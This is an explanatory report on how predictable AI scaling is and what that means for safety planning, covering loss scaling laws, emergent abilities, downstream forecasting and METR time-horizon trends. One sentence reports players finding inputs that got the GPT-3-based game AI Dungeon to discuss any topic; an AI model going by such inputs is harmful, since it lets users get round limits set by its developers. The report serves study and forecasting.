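# Why the predictability of AI scaling matters for safety planning

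## What can be predicted about AI scaling, and why planners care

In artificial intelligence, scaling means improving a system by training a larger model on more data with more computing power. It has driven much of the progress since about 2020 in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Part of that progress follows simple formulas, so a developer can estimate before training how well the finished model will predict text. Safety planning means preparing tests, protections and rules for what such models may be able to do, such as helping an attacker break into a computer network. Forecasts matter to planners because they give warning, but how much warning depends on what the formulas predict, which is less than people often assume.

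### Compute, loss and the scaling law

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions) that determine its output. Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. Researchers usually state it in nats, a logarithmic unit. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per training token.

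A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss as a function of its size, its data or its training compute. For compute the usual form is

L(C) = L₀ + a · C^(−b)

where C is training compute and L is loss. L₀ is a floor, the error that remains however large the model grows, because nobody can fully predict text. The second term is the part that more compute can still remove, and the exponent b sets how quickly it shrinks.

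Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Architectural details such as the ratio of depth to width had little effect. The exponent for compute was 0.050, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11 per cent. Their compute formula had no floor. Later that year, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted the form above, which includes the floor L₀, to images, video and mathematics problems, but they could not yet estimate L₀ for language.

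The early work also contained a serious mistake. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's team advised making the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher but on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0 for Gopher. Much of the difference between the two laws arose because Kaplan's team had used one training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be.

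*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the Chinchilla law from the published data. Its constants give a loss floor of 1.817 nats and, when compute is split well between model size and data, an exponent b of about 0.18. For a model with Chinchilla's size and data, the formula gives a loss of 1.974, which is 0.157 above the floor. Ten times the compute cuts that gap by a third, to 0.104, and the total loss falls to 1.921. Another tenfold increase cuts the gap by a third again, to 0.069. Each tenfold increase therefore removes the same fraction of the remaining gap but a smaller absolute amount. The first increase lowers the total loss by less than 3 per cent, and planners cannot tell from the formula what that reduction will enable a model to do.

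The re-estimate also shows that the constants in a scaling law can be wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues found an error in one of the three fits in the Chinchilla paper, because the fitting program had stopped too early and the published values had been rounded too coarsely. The paper's error bars on that fit were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The faulty fit implied that a model should be trained on about 70 tokens of text per parameter. The corrected fit gives about 20, which agrees with the paper's other two methods. Loss still falls with scale under the corrected fit, but a forecast that depended on the exact published exponents would have been wrong.

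No accepted theory explains why scaling laws hold. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, count at least three candidate explanations and note that existing theory largely ignores the case that matters most for forecasting, in which developers increase model size and data together. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the power law in loss as unexplained. Planners are therefore relying on regularities that have held so far under particular training methods, and no one can say with confidence which changes of method would break them. Kaplan's equations contradicted each other when extended beyond roughly 10,000 petaflop-days of compute (a little under 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten), where they implied a lower loss than the available data could support.

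### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Kaplan and colleagues had already cautioned that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes in what models can do, much as steady economic growth doesn't reveal the inventions behind it. Two years later several of the same people, by then at the AI company Anthropic, developed that remark into a full argument in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), which holds that the overall error of large models is predictable but their specific abilities and harms are not. A company can calculate what a larger model will cost and roughly how much better it will be, so building one is less of a gamble. This speeds development, but it is hard to prepare for a new model when nobody knows which abilities and harms it will have.

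A model's overall loss can be predictable even when its performance on a specific task is not, because loss is an average over a wide variety of text. Any single task is a small part of that text, so performance on it can change sharply while the average barely moves. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day.

The examples of abrupt change given by Ganguli's team come from models that now count as small. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1 per cent of the time; the 13-billion version managed 8 per cent and the 175-billion version 80 per cent. Gopher models below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent on MMLU, where guessing yields 25 per cent, and the full model reached 60 per cent. In a family of Google models that wrote short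 programs, the share of problems solved rose from 6 to 13 per cent when model size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very little gain over the previous hundredfold increase. These curves have few points, and researchers have since disputed how much of the abruptness comes from how the tasks are scored. Ganguli's team say such jumps occur in a minority of tasks but are not rare.

Other examples in the paper have little to do with jumps. AI Dungeon is a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. The researchers also ran their own experiment, testing whether language models could predict if a person under arrest would reoffend, a task they think no language model should perform. They gave models short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and compared the answers with those of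 COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that journalists at ProPublica had criticised for racial bias. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS. When the description included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones; the ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

Accuracy in that experiment rose with model size, without a sudden leap. The surprise was that the models had the ability at all, since nobody had built them for it, and it would have gone unnoticed if nobody had thought to test for it. This failure of foresight differs from the one in the addition example. Better curve-fitting might help predict performance on addition, but it can't help with an ability that no one has thought to measure, because there is no data to fit.

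The paper's evidence on toxic language is more mixed than the rest. Ganguli's team found that their models' output became steadily more toxic as size increased, which would make this harm fairly predictable. But Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 unprompted samples each from Chinchilla and Gopher and found almost no difference in average toxicity (0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher), although Chinchilla was better by nearly every other measure. A planner could not have used the loss to predict whether toxicity would rise or fall.

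The paper closes with five recommendations:

- Governments should fund computing facilities for academics, so that people outside the companies can study large models.
- Developers should get better at "red teaming", which means attacking their own models to find harms before release, and should publish how they do it.
- Companies and governments should try out new forms of oversight, from outside boards with real power to standards and legislation.
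- Funders should pay for better evaluation tools, especially ones that search for new abilities, since a fixed test only measures known ones.
- Researchers should study abrupt jumps in ability, and look for leading indicators that one is about to happen.

Most of these items help people find out what a model can do once it exists, and only the last aims to predict this beforehand. That balance was reasonable in 2022, but it leaves little time between discovering an ability and having to deal with it.

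### Predictable, smooth and slow

Arguments about AI progress often conflate three properties that don't always occur together. Progress is predictable if someone can state in advance, with useful accuracy, what will happen and when. It is smooth if it has no sudden jumps, and slow if people have enough calendar time to respond. A new law that takes effect on a published date is an abrupt but predictable change. AI models' ability to guess whether someone will reoffend grew gradually, but no one predicted it.

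People most often confuse smooth progress with slow progress in the debate about "takeoff", the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Many writers called a gradual takeoff "slow takeoff". The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff could well be quicker in calendar time than one with a sudden jump, and its author weakly expects that it would be. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares a smooth takeoff to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but too steep to ski. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years without any sudden jump.

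AI progress can be perfectly predictable and still too fast for safeguards to keep up. Suppose a test measures how well models break into computer networks, and the best score reliably doubles every six months. Developers have agreed to have stronger safeguards in place when the score reaches 100. Today it is 12.5, so it will reach 100 after three more doublings, in eighteen months. If the safeguards will take another two years to build, they will be six months late, and better forecasting would not change that.

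To be ready, the developers would have had to start preparing when the score was 6.25, one sixteenth of the threshold. If the score doubled every three months instead, it would double eight times in two years, and they would have had to start at about 0.4. A test designed to measure serious attacks might not detect anything at that level. Faster growth therefore shortens the warning time and makes early signs harder to detect.

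### Lead time and preparation time

Two durations matter in that example. Lead time is the time between a credible forecast of a capability and the capability's arrival. Preparation time is the time needed to get tests, safeguards or rules working. Preparation succeeds only if lead time exceeds preparation time, and even then it can fail because people may waste the warning.

A forecast's accuracy is separate from how much warning it gives. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) compares two signals for predicting when an ability will appear during a training run. Both track when the ability appears about equally well, but the one based on an internal precursor of the ability gives a median warning of 975 training steps, while the best rule based on loss gives 50. Planners should prefer the first signal even if it were somewhat less accurate. The definition also includes the word "credible"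 because a correct forecast won't lead to preparation if nobody with the power to act believes it.

Scaling laws relate loss to compute, not time. To estimate lead time, a forecaster also has to predict how fast spending on compute will grow and how fast algorithms will improve. Researchers account for better algorithms with effective compute, which is the amount of compute the old methods would have needed for the same result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls estimates of algorithmic progress highly uncertain. At the upper end of current estimates, developers could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. An error of that size in estimating algorithmic progress can shift the predicted arrival date a good deal, even if the scaling law is exact.

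Some writers conclude that governments should stop relying on forecasts. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) observes that official preparations mostly follow a "predict-then-act" pattern, and argues that this approach suits AI poorly because experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude and even the likeliest scenario will probably not unfold as described. One alternative is the if-then commitment, in which a developer or government decides in advance what it will do once a model crosses a defined capability threshold. Such a commitment does not require predicting when that will happen, but the promised safeguard must be ready by then, so planners still need a forecast to decide when to start building it.

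A more modest response is to plan for the early end of the range of plausible timelines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends this for security and safety policies, because a dangerous capability that catches people unprepared does far more harm than tests run too early. The argument is strong for tests, which take few resources and keep some of their value, but weaker for measures that restrict or delay useful technology, which do real harm if the forecast is wrong. Timelines also affect which kinds of preparation are worth attempting. The chapter *Forecasting*, from an online AI safety textbook, points out that someone who expects transformative AI in five years has reason to favour measures that are quick to put in place, whereas fifty years would leave room for long theoretical research.

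Two claims need testing against the record. The first is that forecasts give people useful time to prepare, which would be false if the forecasts came too late or were too vague about particular abilities to act on. The second is that people can foresee progress and still not be ready when it arrives. Both claims can be true, and the answer may vary by ability.

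## Predicting what a model will be able to do before it is trained

Developers forecast what a large model will be able to do by training a series of small models, fitting a scaling law to their losses, extending that law to the compute of the planned run, and converting the predicted loss into a score on some task. Careful teams can do the first three steps well. Safety planners depend mostly on the fourth, which is by far the least reliable.

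### From small models to a forecast

Small runs take little compute. If a developer increases the data in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size, so one run at a billion parameters uses about as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million. The first source of error is the choice of hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as how far each update moves the parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not estimate a law reliably. With 64 they got an imprecise law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

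Small models were unusually sensitive to these settings. The share of combinations that came close to the best achievable loss was 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters and 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A developer who tunes too little will therefore tend to record losses that are too high, especially for the smallest models. This makes the curve look steeper than it is, so the developer will expect the planned model to perform better than it will.

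Fitting the curve introduces a second error, mostly through the floor L₀, the loss that no amount of compute removes. None of the small models comes near the floor, so their results barely constrain it. *Small-Scale Experiments* compares several independent fits, each using 128 runs. The fits agree near the data, but their estimates of the floor vary widely.

Extending the curve then magnifies the disagreement, because forecasts depend more on the floor the further out they go. The paper's case study compared two places to put the normalisation layers, components that keep the numbers inside a network in a workable range. Giving each design its own floor predicted that one would overtake the other at sizes beyond those tested, while assuming a shared floor for the same experiments predicted that the other would stay ahead. The paper's well-tuned laws did hold up over roughly a tenfold increase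 in scale.

The last step needs a second fitted formula. A common choice is

score = a · e^(c·x) + b

where x measures the model's error on held-out text, and developers estimate a, b and c from the small models' scores. This assumes that the relation found in small models continues unchanged in large ones. It also assumes that the training data stay the same. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, models that reach the same loss on the same training data have the same abilities, even if their architectures differ, but the match breaks down when the data change. Developers who improve their data between one generation and the next lose part of the basis for the comparison.

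### What OpenAI forecast about GPT-4

The best-known demonstration of the method is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on a set of its own code that was not in the training data. The company made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any of the run's partial results. The report includes a graph showing that the final loss fell very close to the curve, but gives no numerical error.

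That is a much longer extrapolation than the tenfold one above. OpenAI had designed its training methods to behave consistently at different scales, which probably explains part of the success. Outsiders can't check this, because the report omits the model's size, compute, data and training method. The report also describes a single run.

OpenAI's second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of programming problems in which a model must write a working Python function. Here the small models had used at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the company registered its predictions before training ended. It did not predict the percentage of problems solved. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, using the formula

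−average[log(pass rate)] = α · C^(−k)

where C is compute and α and k are fitted constants. To estimate a logarithm, every small model has to solve the problem at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI therefore set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and four other groups did almost as well. On the easiest group GPT-4 scored below the forecast.

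OpenAI's forecast covered problems that small models could already solve sometimes. A planner worried about a new dangerous ability is more interested in the kind of problem OpenAI had to leave out.

The report also names a task that remained hard to predict, Hindsight Neglect. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model is first given examples of bets in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. It must then decide whether someone was right to take a bet whose outcome went against the odds, such as a sensible bet that lost. The correct answer depends on the bet's expected value, but in the examples, judging by the outcome alone would also have given the correct answer. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on tasks of this kind, possibly because they chose the tempting wrong answer more consistently. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending the earlier curve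 would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

Forecasters had a trend to extend for Hindsight Neglect, although extending it gave the wrong prediction. Other abilities show no trend in small models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. As compute increases, performance stays near the level of guessing up to some point and then climbs well above it.

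"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" listed dozens of examples of abilities that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. The amount of training compute at which performance rose sharply differed between model families. On one set of arithmetic problems, it was about 2 × 10^22 FLOP for GPT-3 and about 10^23 for Google's LaMDA. Some prompting techniques also worked only at larger scales. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only above roughly 10^23 FLOP, so a developer who tried it only on small models would have concluded that it didn't work.

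Experts can misjudge why scaling up a model has not improved its performance on a task. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected its design or training objective and suggested trying a different architecture. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, later beat chance without that change.

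Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the tasks. As loss falls smoothly, the probability p that a model gets any single token right rises smoothly as well. If a task requires L tokens and the grader gives credit only when all of them are right, the expected score is about p^L. The same arithmetic applies to a task of ten steps that each succeed with probability p:

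| Chance that each step succeeds | Steps right out of ten, on average | Chance of completing the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

A rise in p from 0.70 to 0.95 is enough to take the model from almost always failing to succeeding more often than not. The formula treats the steps as independent, which they rarely are. A model that can correct its mistakes will do better than p^10, and one very hard step can keep the score near zero. The table also shows why OpenAI worked with logarithms. Because log(p^10) is ten times log(p), the sharp bend disappears on that scale.

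The three researchers tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. Exact-match scoring produced the familiar jump in performance. When they scored the same answers by how many characters or digits would have to change to make them correct, performance improved gradually. They also wrote more test questions, because a short test cannot measure very low success rates. A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of success will most likely score zero on 200 questions. With enough questions, every GPT-3 model they tested did better than chance. They also reviewed the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92 per cent had appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and right-or-wrong multiple choice.

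Wei's team had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was improving even in models whose scores had not. But they considered this explanation incomplete, because scores also jump on many classification tasks, which don't require getting a string of steps right. They also could not tell from the falling loss at what scale the jump would come.

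Later work supports them on that point. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two large exam benchmarks with continuous measures, including the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, and still found no improvement until loss fell below a certain value. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that copies of a small model that differed only in their random starting point fell into two separate performance clusters on an addition task, even on a continuous measure. For such an ability, a forecaster can at most estimate before training how likely the model is to acquire it.

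Some tasks may be impossible for models below a certain size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a network cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers, however the answers are scored. This is a strong counterexample to the claim that all jumps are artefacts of scoring, but the task is artificial, and it is unclear how many practical abilities behave the same way. Scoring seems to explain a large share of the published jumps, especially in arithmetic, but some are real.

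A sudden jump in a model's score can matter to a planner even when the scoring method fully explains it. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to break into a network has not broken in, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that tracks the harm. A score that gives partial credit can provide earlier warning, because it rises while the all-or-nothing score is still close to zero.

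### Why single tasks stay hard to forecast

A year later, the same three researchers and six colleagues found that replacing all-or-nothing scores with gradual ones is not enough to make abilities predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) used five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, and tracked individual questions through each stage of scoring. Its main illustration is ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The first stage measures the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer among everything it might write. For about 90 per cent of questions, this correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75). The share fell to 40 per cent when the probability was calculated relative to the other listed options, and fell again when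 that was converted into right or wrong.

The wrong answers make the score hard to predict. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 1 per cent and the strongest wrong option 0.8 per cent, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 2 per cent and the wrong one 3 per cent. Its probability for the correct answer has doubled, as a scaling law might have predicted, but it now gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a developer also has to predict the probability of every plausible wrong answer, which loss is not designed to measure. Using the Brier score, a continuous measure that had removed apparent jumps in the earlier paper, did not restore the correlation.

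These correlations are for single questions. Averaging over a benchmark cancels some of the noise, but not enough to make scores reliably predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks that Samir Gadre and colleagues had studied in 2024. Only 18, or 39 per cent, followed the expected formula closely. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, scattered too widely to fit, or stayed flat before rising sharply.

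Seemingly minor details could change the result. Gadre's team had trained models on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a question-answering test, RedPajama looked better when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web text, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code. On a test of common sense, one research group's models showed a clean trend while the performance of another group's models rose and fell, even though the groups used some of the same training data. Their setups differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

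The 39 per cent figure comes from only one set of models and tasks, and according to the paper, better methods may overcome the difficulties it describes. The paper also counts a task as irregular if its scores follow an S-shaped curve, because forecasters can't reliably extend such a curve from its flat beginning, but other researchers use that shape as a basis for prediction.

### Forecasting from models that already exist

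An S-curve is much easier to fit with data from many models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected results for 77 public models from 21 families instead of training new ones. They found that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. They then used a standard statistical method to reduce eight benchmarks to a few underlying components. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation between models, and the first three accounted for about 97 per cent.

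They then connected compute to a new task by way of these components:

S ≈ θ · log(C) + ν

E ≈ σ(β · S + α)

Here S stands for a model's position on the components, C for its training compute, E for its error rate on the new task and σ for an S-shaped function. The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. The constants α and β describe the task and apply to every family, so researchers can fit a single curve using models from different developers.

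With this method, Ruan and colleagues predicted several supposedly emergent abilities using results from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps, using results from models weaker than GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 prediction could be made only after the model was trained, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's compute and the prediction relied instead on the model's scores on simpler benchmarks. To make predictions about an untrained model, a forecaster has to estimate S from compute using the first equation. That relation fits well within model families, but some families contain only three models, too few to seriously test whether it is linear. The method is strongest for inferring an untested ability in a finished model, which could save evaluators time between training and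 release.

Another approach is to estimate the upper limit of what models reach. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered about 5,000 existing results and evaluated more than 2,000 further models. The models had been through post-training, the additional training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable product. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve to estimate the score that 98 per cent of models with a given amount of pre-training compute should fall below. At 10^24 FLOP, that score is 83 per cent for following instructions, 54 per cent for hard mathematics problems and 42 per cent for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The upper limit is a sensible target for safety planning because the best result anyone can get from a given amount of compute matters more than the average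 developer's result.

To test the boundaries, Zhang and colleagues fitted them on models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the line was within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. This error is in the share of models below the line, not in the predicted scores, and the share can be at most two points too high because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

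The tests also stayed within the range of compute that earlier models had covered, so they are not evidence about a model trained with ten times more compute than any before it. They do show that a boundary can remain valid for several months, which helps in checking whether a newly announced model is likely to approach some level of skill. On the hard mathematics problems, however, new models exceeded the boundary more often than intended, because the best score for a given amount of compute kept rising. The same happened to a lesser degree on instruction-following.

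### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

The exception for mathematics shows a weakness in every forecast that starts from pre-training compute. The scaling laws describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers can then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it to make rewarded behaviour, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, more likely. They can also let the finished model use more computation on each task, by writing out long chains of reasoning or making many attempts. The C in the formula does not include the computation used in either of these ways, so two models with the same C can differ widely in ability.

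In 2023 forecasters had some reason to ignore the effect of post-training. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answer people prefer, and concluded that the model's exam results came mainly from pre-training. Zhang and colleagues still find something similar for knowledge. Models without post-training score close to the boundary for post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions.

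Their data can't show how much of that gap is due to reinforcement learning, because public models also receive other kinds of post-training. But the pattern is consistent with the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), which links the multi-step problem-solving of newer reasoning models to larger-scale reinforcement learning and to search while the model is in use. Pre-training compute therefore appears to predict what a model knows better than it predicts how well the model reasons. Many of the abilities that worry safety planners, such as getting past a network's defences, depend heavily on multi-step reasoning.

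Extra attempts alone can turn a rare success into a common one. A model with a 3 per cent chance of completing a ten-step task has a 46 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent tries. If failures have few consequences and success is easy to recognise, an attacker can get this improvement from the same model by paying for more computation. Anyone forecasting a dangerous ability therefore needs to state how many attempts, or how much computation per task, they are assuming.

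Forecasters can partly correct for known techniques. Ruan and colleagues report that they could predict, from weak models, how much stronger ones would gain from chain-of-thought prompting and from self-consistency, which means sampling several answers and taking the most common. Nobody can do this for a technique that doesn't exist yet. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, a new training method would show up only once an unusual number of models had appeared above the boundary. Such a gain also needs no new pre-training run, so a government that watches only for very large runs could miss it.

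### What a safety team can forecast

The precision of a forecast depends mainly on how closely the predicted quantity is related to the loss, and on whether existing models already have some success at the task.

| Quantity | Evidence | How precise |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a fixed set of text | OpenAI, from models with at most 1/10,000 of the compute | Very close for GPT-4, with no published error figure |
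| Average success on problems that small models sometimes solve | OpenAI, from models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute | Close for five of six groups of problems, too high for the easiest |
| Upper limit of scores on an established benchmark | Zhang and colleagues, from earlier models with similar compute | Stable on four of six benchmarks, too low for mathematics |
| Score on one particular task, from loss | Lourie and colleagues, 46 tasks | Regular on 18 tasks |
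| An ability that no existing model shows | No tested method | Unknown |

A dangerous ability can belong in either the second or the last row of the table, depending on how a team tests for it. If the team counts only complete break-ins, small models will fail every time, leaving no trend to extrapolate. If it instead divides an attack into steps and runs each model many times on every step, it may get success rates that it can extrapolate to larger models, as OpenAI did for coding. It can then multiply the predicted rates to estimate how often a larger model would complete the whole attack.

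Such a forecast should be a range, and the range will often be wide. Suppose the team expects the next model to succeed at each of ten steps with a probability of 0.90, give or take 0.03. The chance of completing the whole attack then lies between 25 and 48 per cent. If the capability threshold is 30 per cent, the team cannot tell whether the next model will cross it, even though its forecast for each step is good. It would be safer to prepare for the upper end.

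The forecast also applies only to a specific amount of training compute, kind of post-training and budget per task, so the team has to redo it when any of these changes.

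## Extrapolating capability trends over time, and how past forecasts turned out

Scaling laws don't predict dates, so many forecasters plot some measure of capability against time. The resulting trend reflects everything developers did to improve their models, including methods nobody had thought of when the trend began. But it doesn't show why the models improved. It continues only while all those causes together produce progress at the same rate, and it gives no warning that the rate is about to change.

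### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed while checking the task. It then runs the model six times on every task, and a program scores the results.

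For each model METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates success to task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The horizon for 80 per cent success lies on the same curve and can be far shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR's first estimates for the model were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

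The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and models usually finish much faster. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's contractors start each task without background, as a new employee would, so someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

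To estimate a doubling time, METR plots the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth. METR also tried fitting linear growth and a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a finite date, to the data up to March 2025. Both fitted much worse.

### How the doubling time changed

In March 2025 METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and measured 14 of the models again (METR, 2026). With the new measurements, the estimated doubling time depended heavily on which years the fit included.

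| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The long-run doubling time barely changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. The recent doubling times got shorter because the new tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, so a doubling time depends partly on which tasks are used. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

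In March METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the forecasting group AI Futures Project and Anthropic were near four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives four months. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimated from the January data that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of developers' compute spending and could no longer expand so quickly.

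*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, tested how errors in the human times would affect METR's results. METR treats each task's length as exactly known and ignores failed human attempts. Allowing for uncertainty in the task lengths changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, the doubling time could change as well, but this possibility remains untested.

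Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. Fithian dropped that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

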